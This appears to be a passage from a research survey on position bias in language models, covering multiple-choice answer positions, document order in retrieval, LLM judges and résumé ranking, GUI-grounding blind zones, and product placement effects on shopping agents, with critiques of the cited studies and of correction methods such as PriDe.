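Li and colleagues ran this test on eight models, ranging from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion adjustable numbers, to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion. They used MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects. Some prompts asked the model to answer directly, and others asked it to think step by step first. Each prompt contained either five solved examples or none. The table gives the gap between the best and worst positions in percentage points.

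| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
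| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The results only partly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are less biased. The smallest model had the largest gaps when it answered directly, but above that size the pattern was uneven. Without examples, Qwen3-235B had nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 had a much larger gap than its smaller predecessor.

Adding five examples increased the gap for three models and slightly reduced it for the other five. The most extreme case is Qwen3-1.7B, whose score fell by 56.9 points when the right answer moved from A to B. The letters of the correct answers in the examples may have caused this, but Li and colleagues describe them inconsistently, suggesting in one place that they were unevenly distributed and in another that an even distribution made the bias worse. Five examples cannot cover four letters evenly, so some imbalance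 was unavoidable.

Without examples, step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap for six of the eight models. It left GPT-5.2's gap unchanged at 3.6 points and widened DeepSeek-V3.2's from 1.6 to 3.4. GPT-5.2 had its largest English gap, 8.1 points, when it reasoned step by step after five examples.

The gaps were often larger in other languages. Li and colleagues gave the models 1,425 translated questions in each of Spanish, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, with a step-by-step prompt. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese but only 4.1 in Spanish. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic but stayed below 4 in the other three languages. DeepSeek-V4 stayed below 4 points in every language. The gaps of 20.8 and 29.5 points are too large to be chance, but isolated outliers like these could come from how the test extracted letters from the models' answers. Counting the wrong letters would help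 settle this. An English test is not enough to show that a model will ignore position in other languages.

Some models also have a thinking mode, in which they produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues report that thinking models are nearly immune to position bias, but they tested only DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 this way. Thinking made V3.2's scores more even. V4's scores were already nearly even with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, so thinking had little left to improve, and it slightly lowered V4's accuracy. The evidence for near-immunity on these questions therefore comes mostly from one model.

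### What has changed since 2023

The gaps used to be larger. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved the right answers in MMLU for several of the 20 models they studied. GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, scored 74.2% with the right answers at C and 60.9% with them at D, a gap of 13.3 points. GPT-5.2, also answering directly without examples, has a gap of 3.6 points on the same benchmark.

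Moving the right answers affected other models of the time more. Llama-30B scored 68.2% with all the right answers at A and 41.2% with them at D, while an instruction-trained version of Falcon-40B scored 38.3% at A and 69.1% at D. With the answers at A, Llama-30B outscored GPT-3.5-turbo, although it was 14 points behind on the ordinary test. A developer could have made one model look better than another just by choosing where to put the answers.

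Zheng and colleagues also tried telling GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and asking it to think step by step, but neither did much to reduce its bias. Step-by-step reasoning seems to work better for most of the newer models, perhaps because they are better at reasoning.

### A letter or a slot

In an ordinary test, the letter D always labels the last option, so moving the right answer does not show whether a model favours the letter or the slot. Researchers can find out by swapping the labels, for example by labelling the options B, D, A, C in order. A model that favours the letter D will now tend to choose the second option, while one that favours the last slot will still choose the last option, now labelled C. Researchers can also remove the labels and ask the model to write out its answer, which should eliminate a preference for a letter but not for a slot.

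Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo with the answer letters shuffled and with them removed. The standard deviation of its success rate, depending on the letter of the right answer, was 5.5 points in the ordinary format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. They concluded that the model mostly favoured certain letters. Across the 20 models, removing the letters usually reduced the bias, but some, including Llama-30B, still had a pronounced preference for certain slots.

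More recent studies have found stronger preferences for particular positions. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* describes the bias on its legal questions as "positional first and token-dependent second" (the tokens are the letters). *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) asked 30 models to choose between a short-term and a long-term option. Many models reversed their choice when the two options traded places, especially for time horizons of one to five years. Changing the labels from a and b to x and y mostly made no difference, though it mattered more at those same horizons.

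Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models lists of up to 160 numbered options. The models favoured options near the beginning, and still did so when the numbering ran backwards, so the low numbers cannot have caused this.

The newer studies used different tasks, including choices with no right answer and very long lists, so they don't establish that models have switched from favouring letters to favouring slots. Letters can also counteract a preference for a slot. Some Llama-2 models became slightly more biased when Zheng and colleagues removed the letters, and Tang and colleagues saw a similar effect in models that write questions.

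Removing labels can also change more than the cue. In *SCOPE* (2025), Jeong, Kim and Whangbo tested Claude 3 Haiku on MMLU, where it scored 67.6% in the ordinary format, 67.1% without labels and 64.6% with the options in random order. With both changes, it scored 23.8%, slightly worse than guessing. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to the loss of shortcuts. But the model seems unlikely to have lost nearly all its knowledge when each change alone lowered its score by 3 points or less. A problem with matching unlabelled answers to shuffled options seems more likely.

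### Correcting a score for position

The simplest correction is to ask each question several times with the options in different orders and average the results. With four options, four orders are enough to put every option in every slot once. This removes both kinds of preference from the average, but it requires four times as many queries.

Zheng and colleagues developed a cheaper method called PriDe. They assume that the probability a model gives to slot $i$ combines a fixed preference for that slot and its letter, called the prior, with the model's belief about the option $o_i$ that is there:

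$$P_{\text{observed}}(i)\;\propto\;P_{\text{prior}}(i)\times P_{\text{belief}}(o_i).$$

Suppose a model has to say whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia. With Sydney at A and Canberra at B, it gives A 60% and B 40%, so it answers Sydney. With the cities swapped, it gives A 86% and B 14%, so it answers Canberra. Averaging the two orders gives Canberra, the right answer, $(40+86)/2=63\%$.

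PriDe uses the same two results to estimate the prior. Each city was once at A and once at B, so multiplying the probabilities for each letter cancels out the model's beliefs about the cities:

$$\text{A}:\ \sqrt{0.60\times0.86}\approx0.72,\qquad \text{B}:\ \sqrt{0.40\times0.14}\approx0.24.$$

These give a prior of about 75% for A and 25% for B when rescaled to add up to 1. The next question needs to be asked in only one order. If the model gives A 70% and B 30%, dividing by the prior gives $0.70/0.75=0.93$ for A and $0.30/0.25=1.2$ for B, so the corrected answer is B. If it gives A 90%, the corrected values are 1.2 and 0.4, and the answer is still A.

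PriDe averages the priors from a small sample of questions. If 5% of the questions go through all four orders and the rest through one, the test takes 15% more computation than usual, compared with 300% more if every question goes through all four. Zheng and colleagues found that priors from one subject worked reasonably well in others, although accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were very different. Li and colleagues' results suggest that testers should estimate a new prior for each language and each type of prompt.

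The corrections mostly changed answers in which the model had low confidence, as in the example. A model with the same 75% preference for A will still choose the right answer at B if, without that preference, it would favour that answer by 20 to 1. In the comparison between 2023 and 2026, GPT-5.2's gap could therefore be smaller than GPT-3.5-turbo's because it is more often confident in the right answer, even if its position preference is just as strong. Estimating priors for both models would show whether the preference has weakened.

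*PageRecall* (2026) reports that a system for answering questions about scientific papers chose D for 22 of 50 questions. The developers then used three orderings of the answer options and took a majority vote, keeping the original answer if all three disagreed. This changed four answers, all from wrong to right, and raised accuracy from 84% to 92%. Four answers are too few to show how much the method would help elsewhere, and the system still chose D 20 times.

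The benefits can be larger with long lists. When Lin and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 160 options, combining its answers from several shuffled orders raised its accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Dividing the options into small groups and comparing the winners helped about as much. Step-by-step reasoning also raised accuracy, but did little to reduce the preference for early options.

Jeong and colleagues estimate a model's position preference from prompts without meaningful content, then put the right answers more often in the positions it rarely chooses. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3% when the right answers were only in its least favoured positions. This is a useful stress test but a harsh way to score a model. Random placement already limits a model that ignores content to 25%, and putting the right answers in positions it rarely chooses lowers its score further.

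Changing the order of the options cannot correct for clues in the options themselves. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* separates such clues from position bias by hiding the question, showing only the options, and moving the right one through all four slots. A model that goes only by slot will be right in each slot as often as it chooses that slot, so its four scores must add up to 100%. If they add up to more, the model must be responding to something in the right options. The model with the strongest preference for a slot was not the one that relied most on such clues.

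### An answer among twenty documents

Other tests move a document instead of an option. Language models often answer questions from a set of retrieved documents, only one of which may contain the answer. In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used that document less well in the middle of the set than at either end. According to Li and colleagues, GPT-3.5's score dropped by more than 20 points.

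Li and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. They put the right document first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last among 20, and asked 500 questions in each language. Most models still did better at the ends than in the middle, but the gaps were much smaller. In English, they ranged from 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B. The largest gap in any language was 9.8 points, for Qwen3-1.7B in Spanish.

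Some of these gaps could be noise, because random variation usually separates the best and worst of five scores even when position has no effect. If a model answered 70% of the questions correctly and its results at the five positions were independent, chance would produce an average gap of nearly 5 points. Reusing the same questions at every position makes the chance gap smaller, but a gap of 2 or 3 points is still weak evidence of bias.

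The test was also fairly easy, because the other 19 documents were random picks from the same dataset and most of them probably had little to do with the question. Modern systems can read far more than 20 documents at once. Models have improved at the original kind of test, but these results don't rule out a large drop in accuracy when the answer is in the middle of a much longer or more confusing text.

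Here too, thinking mode made the two DeepSeek models' scores more even. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without. In 25 of these, the ordinary mode had failed to resolve a conflict between documents, and in 18 it had not cited the most relevant document. They could not explain the other 22.

If a model is less accurate when the right answer is in a middle document, and most of its wrong answers come from the first document, then it has a standing preference for the beginning rather than the blind spot in the middle that the drop suggests.

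### Judging answers and ranking applicants

Developers often use language models as judges to compare two answers, and some employers use them to compare job applicants. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the order of the candidates matters most when they are close in quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, can also have a position bias.

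In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 models compare pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points and Qwen3-8B by 19.2. GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points, so newer models were not always better. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in the models that had it, so these models might do better in normal use.

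Qwen3-8B was also the most consistent judge when Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparison with the answers in the same order. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent, so repeating a test without swapping the answers can make a biased judge look reliable.

They also counted how often swapping the answers changed a verdict. The median was 9% on ordinary chatbot answers and 17% on a harder set with objectively correct answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. This is consistent with order mattering most when a judge is unsure, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on the harder set.

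A judge's bias can differ greatly between tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points away from an even split in Norman and colleagues' test on chatbot answers. When *BayesJudge* (2026) had it compare summaries, its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second for 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more balanced, choosing whichever summary came second for 68 pairs and whichever came first for 38.

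Studies of job applicants differ on which position models favour. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) created pairs of résumés with known differences in qualifications, so that one applicant was clearly stronger. All four models they tested chose the stronger applicant more often when that résumé came second, Nemotron-3-Ultra 58% more often and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models chose it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues infer that the models then favoured the weaker applicant, but they may not have, because they could also declare a tie. In lists of four, the strongest applicant did best when listed last.

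Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found a small advantage for the first applicant instead. They asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to rank sets of four applications for jobs, loans or urgent medical care. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by an average of 0.11 places. That is about twice the largest effect they found for race or gender, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Researchers who test for discrimination without balancing the order of applicants could easily mistake one effect for the other.

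When the four applications differed only in the name or a minor detail such as a hobby, the models ranked them equal every time. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, and they point out that a forced choice between identical applications would have measured little besides the effect of position.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) offers a more charitable reading of some order effects, arguing that models use position to express indifference when they have to choose. Asked to choose between \$3,000 and a car, for example, GPT-4o answered A whichever option was labeled A. Averaging over both orders turns such a pair into an even split, and models of GPT-4o's preferences that did this were better at predicting choices that were not used to fit them.

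But order can also lead to worse choices. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) studied choices between résumés and between colours, and distinguished cases where order only breaks a tie from cases where it distorts the model's judgment. Roy and colleagues' results are hard to explain as tie-breaking, because the stronger applicants had qualifications that the weaker ones lacked.

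Step-by-step reasoning may not help with choices that have no right answer. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), reasoning greatly increased the estimated order bias of all four small models tested, and reversed its direction in Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues found that reasoning reduced the same model's order bias on exam questions. Reasoning can find the right answer to an exam question, but when there is no right answer, a model may just produce reasons for the option it was already inclined to choose.

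### Preferences that were there before the task

Ko and colleagues chose their models' training data, so they could trace the preference for the first sentence to it. With finished language models, the origin of a preference is usually unknown. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent preference for particular answer letters among models of different sizes from the same family, even though these had trained on the same data. This is evidence against the explanation that models simply favor whichever letter was most often correct in their training data. The preference could still be learned, because models of different sizes could learn different rules from the same data.

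Preferences that come from the examples in a prompt are easier to trace. For *ABCD* (2026), researchers gave models nonsense questions after five solved examples and moved the answers to different positions. Guessing would score 25%, but some models consistently reached 95%. Since the questions had no meaningful answer, the models must have been following the examples. Replacing the answer letters with dashes reduced the scores, but Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B still did very well, so the letters were only part of the pattern they followed.

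*Faithful or Just Plausible?* found the opposite with medical questions. Three examples with the right answer at B had almost no effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. When the right answer was elsewhere, they chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. The two studies used different models, but the questions probably matter too. A capable model can use what it knows about medicine to answer a medical question, whereas the pattern in the examples is its only guide to a nonsense question.

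Qwen3-1.7B's gap of 56.9 points probably has more than one cause. The model already favoured some positions without examples, when its gap was 15.3 points, and adding examples made the gap much wider. To find out whether it was copying the positions of the right answers in the examples, one would have to move those answers and see whether its errors moved with them.

These distinctions determine whether "goal misgeneralization" is the right term. The coin agent learned to run to the end of the level because that earned the reward throughout training. A model that chooses A when it can't tell which answer is right may never have trained on data where A was usually right. In that case, it has not generalized from a misleading pattern, and its preference would have made it somewhat less accurate during training too. If GPT-4o was indifferent between the money and the car, its answer was not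 a mistake.

A preference that the model copied from skewed training data is a better candidate for goal misgeneralization, provided the model could have found the right answer. Step-by-step reasoning helps to check whether it could. With five examples, it reduced Qwen3-1.7B's gap between positions from 56.9 to 5.5 points, so the model can find right answers in all four positions about equally well. By Shah and colleagues' standard, if a better prompt brings out an ability, that is evidence against a capability failure. But it doesn't show where the preference came from, and without knowing that, a large gap is not enough to establish goal misgeneralization.

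## Moving the target on a screen: tests on computer-use models

Before a computer-use model can save a file, it has to find the save button in a screenshot. Researchers call this step GUI (graphical user interface) grounding. The model receives the screenshot and an instruction, and returns the coordinates of a point to click. The click counts as correct if the point is inside the target.

Standard grounding benchmarks, such as ScreenSpot-Pro's collection of screenshots from professional software, have each target in one fixed place and give a single score. If a model misses a small icon in the lower right corner, the score can't show whether the icon itself or its position caused the miss. A model that has learned where save buttons usually are will score well if the benchmark's save buttons are there too. Real screens are less predictable because people resize windows, scroll pages and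 change the zoom.

### The same icon in 1,600 places

For *ScreenHaystack*, Li and colleagues (a different group from the one that tested GPT-5.2 on exam questions) pasted icons into screenshots and asked models to click them. They used ten large screenshots and three icons: a red star, a red circle with the text "OK", and a clock with the word "clock" beside it. They divided each screenshot into a grid of 40 by 40 cells and placed each icon in every cell in turn, which gave 48,000 probes. They calculated each model's accuracy in each cell to map its blind zones.

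Li and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows how much of the screen each model handled with less than 80% accuracy. The averages and the remaining cells can be calculated from the other results they report.

| Model | Average accuracy | Share of cells below 80% | Accuracy in those cells | Accuracy in the other cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92% | 8.19% | 70.53% | 94% |
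| UI-Venus-Ground-7B | 86% | 22.00% | 47.39% | 97% |
| GTA1-7B | 79% | 46.31% | 66.52% | 90% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 73% | 62.81% | 64.84% | 88% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61% | 45.63% | 19.46% | 96% |

The most surprising result is that the larger of the two Qwen3-VL models had a much bigger blind area than the smaller one. The larger model was almost always right in just over half of the screen and wrong four times out of five in the rest, including a pronounced band near the middle. The smaller model's test should have been harder, because its icons were mostly 24 pixels wide instead of 40. Larger language models were not reliably less affected by position either.

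Such a sharp split suggests that the 32B model has a specific fault, since generally poor vision should have lowered accuracy across the whole screen. The scoring counts any answer without usable coordinates as wrong, including a reply that the icon isn't visible. Counting these answers inside and outside the band would show whether the model's errors inside the band are clicks in the wrong place or failures to answer.

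The share of cells below 80% is a poor measure of weak regions for models whose average accuracy is near or below 80%. Each cell had only 30 probes, so its accuracy also depends on luck. If UI-TARS-1.5-7B had the same 73% chance of success everywhere, roughly 70% of its cells would still fall below the threshold, more than the observed 62.81%. For GTA1-7B, the same calculation gives about 45%, almost exactly the observed share. The size of their blind areas is therefore not evidence of weak regions, though both models do have them, mostly towards the right of the screen.

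For their tests on real screenshots, Li and colleagues avoided this problem by defining each model's blind zones as the 20% of cells where it performed worst. The zones seem fairly stable. When they repeated the mapping for UI-Venus-Ground-7B with ten other screenshots, the old and new zones overlapped across 82% of their combined area.

### From pasted icons to real buttons

On ScreenSpot-Pro, all five models did worse on targets inside their own blind zones, by an average of 11.3 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B had the largest gap, scoring 52.9% outside its zone and 36.8% inside, and Qwen3-VL-32B had the smallest, scoring 54.7% and 47.6%. The 32B model's weakness is probably greater than its gap suggests. It is weak on nearly half of the screen, but its blind zone is limited to 20% of the cells, so more than half of the weak area is counted as outside the zone.

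The gap for the 8B model, on the other hand, overstates the effect of position. The model finds text much more easily than icons, and judging by its scores, icons made up 51% of the targets inside its blind zones but 35% of those outside. Li and colleagues correctly report that the gap persists for icons and text separately, but with the same mix of targets in both areas, the overall gap would shrink from 16.1 points to about 8.

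Moving the same target removes this problem. Li and colleagues shifted every pixel of a screenshot by the same distance, and whatever left the picture at one edge came back in at the opposite edge. For a screenshot of width $W$ and height $H$, a pixel at $(x,y)$ moves to

$$x'=(x+\Delta x)\bmod W,\qquad y'=(y+\Delta y)\bmod H .$$

The target keeps its appearance and nearly always its neighbours, and only its place in the picture changes.

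| Move | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| From outside a blind zone to inside | −17.6 |
| From inside to outside | +8.1 |
| From outside to another place outside | −0.6 |
| From inside to another place inside | −0.4 |

Every model lost accuracy when targets moved into its weak regions and gained accuracy when they moved out. GTA1-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost the most, 30.2 and 28.8 points, which is much better evidence of weak regions than their shares of cells below 80%. The last two rows are controls in which the shifts also cut the screenshot in two and put its edges in the middle, so the cut itself can't explain the losses. The gains were smaller than the losses, probably because many of the targets in the weak regions were hard to find anywhere.

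This is among the cleanest relocation tests on finished models, but it doesn't explain why the zones are where they are. Li and colleagues checked whether the Qwen3-VL models miss targets near the borders of the small squares that the models divide an image into. The 8B model was about 5 points less accurate near the borders, but the 32B model was slightly more accurate there, so the borders are not a general explanation.

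### Leaving regions out of training

Menus and toolbars sit along the edges of most programs, so training screenshots probably contain many targets in some regions and few in others. Li and colleagues tested whether such gaps can cause blind zones. They made their own data by placing the same icon on various backgrounds, then removed the examples with targets in certain regions. They trained two models on the rest and tested them on the whole screen.

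When Li and colleagues removed a range of horizontal positions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 94.40%, and when they removed a range of vertical positions, it scored 95.30%. When they removed examples by both coordinates, which left a two-dimensional gap, it scored 77.40%. Phi-3.5-Vision, a smaller model, scored 76.86%, 79.30% and 53.90% in the same three conditions. Li and colleagues conclude that a model can fill a gap in one coordinate from what it has learned about the other, but does worse when a whole area has had few examples.

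These scores are averages over the whole screen, so they don't separate the removed area from the rest. They also don't show whether the models clicked the nearest place where they had seen targets, which would be closer to a return than to a blind zone.

Moving some training targets into the gaps raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score in the two-coordinate experiment to 94.10% and Phi-3.5-Vision's to 82.20%. This reversed much of the drop in their scores, but it is not evidence that the zones in finished models also came from gaps in training data.

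### Zooming out and shuffling buttons

Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested more ordinary changes in *GUI-Perturbed*. They took 390 steps from recorded tasks on websites and reopened the saved pages in a browser to alter them and take new screenshots. One version shrank the page to 70%, a zoom level many people use. Another shuffled the order of buttons and changed the styling. A third only made the text smaller.

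The tests covered three models with 7 billion parameters each: Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two models built on it, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GTA1-7B. The ScreenHaystack tests also included the latter two. The instructions either named the target or described it by a neighbour, as in "the button above 'Email'". Each model answered with and without written reasoning, which gave 4,680 comparisons between an original page and each altered version.

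| Change to the page | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Net loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 5.2 |
| Shuffled buttons and new styling | 378 | 320 | 1.2 |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 0.7 |

The zoom lowered each model's score by 3 to 8 points, depending on the type of instruction. New styling and shuffled buttons changed nearly as many individual outcomes as the zoom did but hardly affected the average, because almost as many answers became right as became wrong. Comparing only average scores would therefore miss the tasks that a model got right before the redesign and wrong after it. Repeating the test on unchanged pages would show how many answers change without any redesign.

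Wang and colleagues conclude from the zoom result that the models remember absolute positions at a fixed scale. This may be partly right, but the zoom also shrinks each target to about half its area, and smaller targets are harder to hit. The version with smaller text does little to control for this, because most of the buttons stayed about the same size. The ScreenHaystack maps give another reason for doubt. If zooming out pulls a page towards its top left corner, it moves targets away from the right side of the screen, where UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GTA1-7B are weak. If blind zones were the only factor, these two models should have gained a little accuracy, but both lost accuracy.

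The largest losses came when the instruction described the target by reference to a neighbour instead of naming it. On the original pages, where the target had not been moved, this change cut GTA1-7B's accuracy from 92.8% to 65.8% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B's from 91.0% to 35.0%. So models that are sensitive to where a target is on the screen can still be bad at locating it relative to something else.

### Where the wrong clicks land

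A model that falls back on positions learned in training should click where such targets usually appear. ScreenHaystack is not well suited to detecting this, because its red star has no usual place on a screen, though its clock does, since most computers show the time in a corner. Comparing the wrong clicks for the clock with those for the star would be a simple way to look for this habit, but Li and colleagues combined the three icons in their maps.

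Their control shifts are more informative. Moving real buttons between places outside the blind zones lowered scores by only 0.6 points on average. Models that relied heavily on the buttons' usual positions should have lost more, provided the shifts moved the buttons well away from those positions. The shuffled buttons in GUI-Perturbed also suggest that models don't rely heavily on usual positions, but the evidence is weaker because the styling changed too. A model that expected a familiar order should have lost far more answers than it gained.

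The best evidence that models return to a target's usual spot comes from Wang and colleagues' tests on zoomed pages. Some clicks landed where the target had been at normal size, on whatever was there now. The models saw only the zoomed screenshot, so they could not have remembered the spot from earlier in the test. They could have learned it in training, from screenshots of the same or similar sites.

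Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and a mistake about scale would look the same. On a page shrunk to 70%, a button that was 1,000 pixels from the left edge is now at 700. A model that finds the button but gives its coordinates as though the page were at normal size will click at 1,000, the old place, even on a site it has never seen. Swapping two buttons of the same size would separate the explanations, because a model with a scale problem would have no reason to click where the target used to be. Wang and colleagues' pages with shuffled buttons could provide such a test if someone compared the number of clicks on the old places with the number on other buttons nearby.

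A model may also keep clicking the same point because it can't see the target. Li and colleagues found that very small icons can cause this, with the model giving identical coordinates wherever the icon is. This is a capability failure, though from the clicks alone it could look like a learned place. They therefore chose icons large enough for the models to see, and a test for returns would need the same precaution.

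Most of the results on screens therefore show uneven accuracy and not a return, and they come from fairly small models. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven complete agents, six running on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8, under 42 kinds of everyday disturbance, such as pop-ups, delays and rotated phone screens. The disturbances reduced the agents' success rates by 13.8% to 78.6% relative to their original values. Agents built on much stronger models are still sensitive to changes in an interface, but only some of the disturbances moved a target, and those also changed other things.

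Targets also move in ordinary use, because two people who open the same app see different content. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) gave six phone agents the same tasks on screens filled with different users' content. The agents' step completion rate was 7 to 15 percentage points lower on screens whose content depended on the user, often because they picked the wrong item. An agent that always opened the second chat in a list would make this kind of mistake, but so would one that confused two similar names. Changing only the order of the items would distinguish these two causes.

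### Why retraining helped in one study and not in the other

Both groups tried to fix their models by training them on more varied data. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on Click-100k, a collection of about 101,000 grounding examples. They also trained two versions with 23,392 altered copies added, made by cropping and padding screenshots to move the targets. The targets were moved to random positions in one version and into the model's blind zones in the other.

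| Training | Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|
| None | 50.28% |
| Click-100k | 59.45% |
| Click-100k and randomly moved copies | 60.38% |
| Click-100k and copies moved into blind zones | 61.47% |

Training on copies aimed at the blind zones worked better than training on random ones in all three repetitions. But most of the improvement came from ordinary training, and the difference between 60.38% and 61.47% is about 17 of the benchmark's nearly 1,600 targets. ScreenSpot-Pro also keeps its targets in fixed places, so the gain doesn't show that the model became less sensitive to position. Li and colleagues' evidence for reduced sensitivity is a map made with one icon on one background, which has visibly fewer weak regions after the training. Repeating their relocation test on the retrained model would be more convincing.

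Wang and colleagues retrained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on pages with altered styling, text size and zoom. Its accuracy on unaltered pages was 63.3% before retraining, 63.1% after 6,500 examples, and 61.4% after three passes through about 25,000. Zooming the page lowered its accuracy about as much as it had before. Accuracy was 62.9% after one pass through 25,000 of the altered pages, and the same after one pass through 25,000 real examples from other collections.

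Both studies trained their models with LoRA, using the same capacity setting. LoRA leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers, equal to 0.042% of the model in Wang and colleagues' case. They suspect that this is too little for the model to learn to handle a changing layout. They may be right, but the method alone can't explain why the two groups got different results.

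A more likely reason is the starting model. Qwen3-VL-8B is a general model and gained 9 points from ordinary grounding examples. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had already trained extensively on screens (the published recipe for its predecessor used 18.4 million grounding examples), and even ordinary examples made it slightly worse. Altered examples are unlikely to help a model that no longer benefits from ordinary ones.

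The altered examples also differed. Li and colleagues first measured where their model was weak and then put targets there. Wang and colleagues varied the look and scale of whole pages, which moves targets, but not specifically to places where the model is weak. They also had no comparison training set with the same pages unaltered, so their results don't isolate the effect of the alterations.

Li and colleagues found that placing extra examples in weak regions adds about a point to an ordinary benchmark score, and Wang and colleagues found that general variety did not make a specialized model more robust. These findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Researchers could settle the disagreement by training both models on the same screenshots, with and without moved targets, and testing them on relocated buttons.

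### Place against colour and size

A grounding test has only one right target, but an agent that shops for someone often has several acceptable options. A product's position on the page can affect which one the agent buys, and so can a bright background or a large picture. On real pages these often occur together, because shops put the products they want to sell at the top and make them stand out.

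Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, separated them by changing one thing at a time. They took saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR, and chose the first item on each page as the target. They changed its place, size, background, lettering or sharpness, but not its content. Four agents scrolled through each page and picked the best item, with 50 attempts per version. The table shows how often they clicked the target.

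| Agent | Original page | Target moved to last place | Target moved to a sidebar | Most effective background colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 7B | 25.6% | 11.0% | 6.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 61.0% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 28.0% | 3.0% | 13.0% | 77.0% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 36.4% | 0.8% | 5.5% | 49.6% |

Both place and colour had large effects on the same item. The last column exaggerates the effect of colour because it gives each agent's best result from several colours. On average, a coloured background added 11.7 points. Enlarging the item by half raised Qwen3-VL-8B's rate from 32% to 68%, but the effect of size across all agents and sites could be due to chance. Among the changes of place, only moving the item to last place had an effect that was clearly not due to chance. Moving it to a sidebar is also a less pure test of position, because it puts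 the item among menus and advertisements.

Unlike an item at the bottom of a single screenshot, the last item on a long page may go unseen because the agent stops scrolling before reaching it. Yu and colleagues counted how often each agent mentioned the target in its written reasoning. For OpenAI's agent, the rate fell from 64.8% to 14.8% when the target was last, which suggests that it often didn't notice the item. But it clicked the target in only 0.8% of attempts, so even when it did notice the item, it nearly always chose something else. For UI-TARS, mentions and clicks both fell by about half, which fits the simpler explanation that an agent can't choose an item it hasn't seen.

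In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash eight products in two rows of four, all visible without scrolling. In each of 500 versions per product type, they shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings, review counts and badges. Because the positions were random, good products were no more likely than bad ones to be at the top.

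They fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product has a score $U_j$ made up of separate contributions from its place, price, rating and so on, and the probability of choosing product $j$ is

$$P(j)=\frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8}e^{U_k}} .$$

For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score, and the second column adds 0.557 compared with the fourth. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the second position in the top row multiplies its odds of being chosen by $e^{1.781}$, or about 6. If Claude chose the product 4.5% of the time in the corner, it would choose it about 22% of the time in the new position.

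All three models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the third and fourth. These preferences remained when the models received the products as a plain text list, so they did not come mainly from how the models processed images. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

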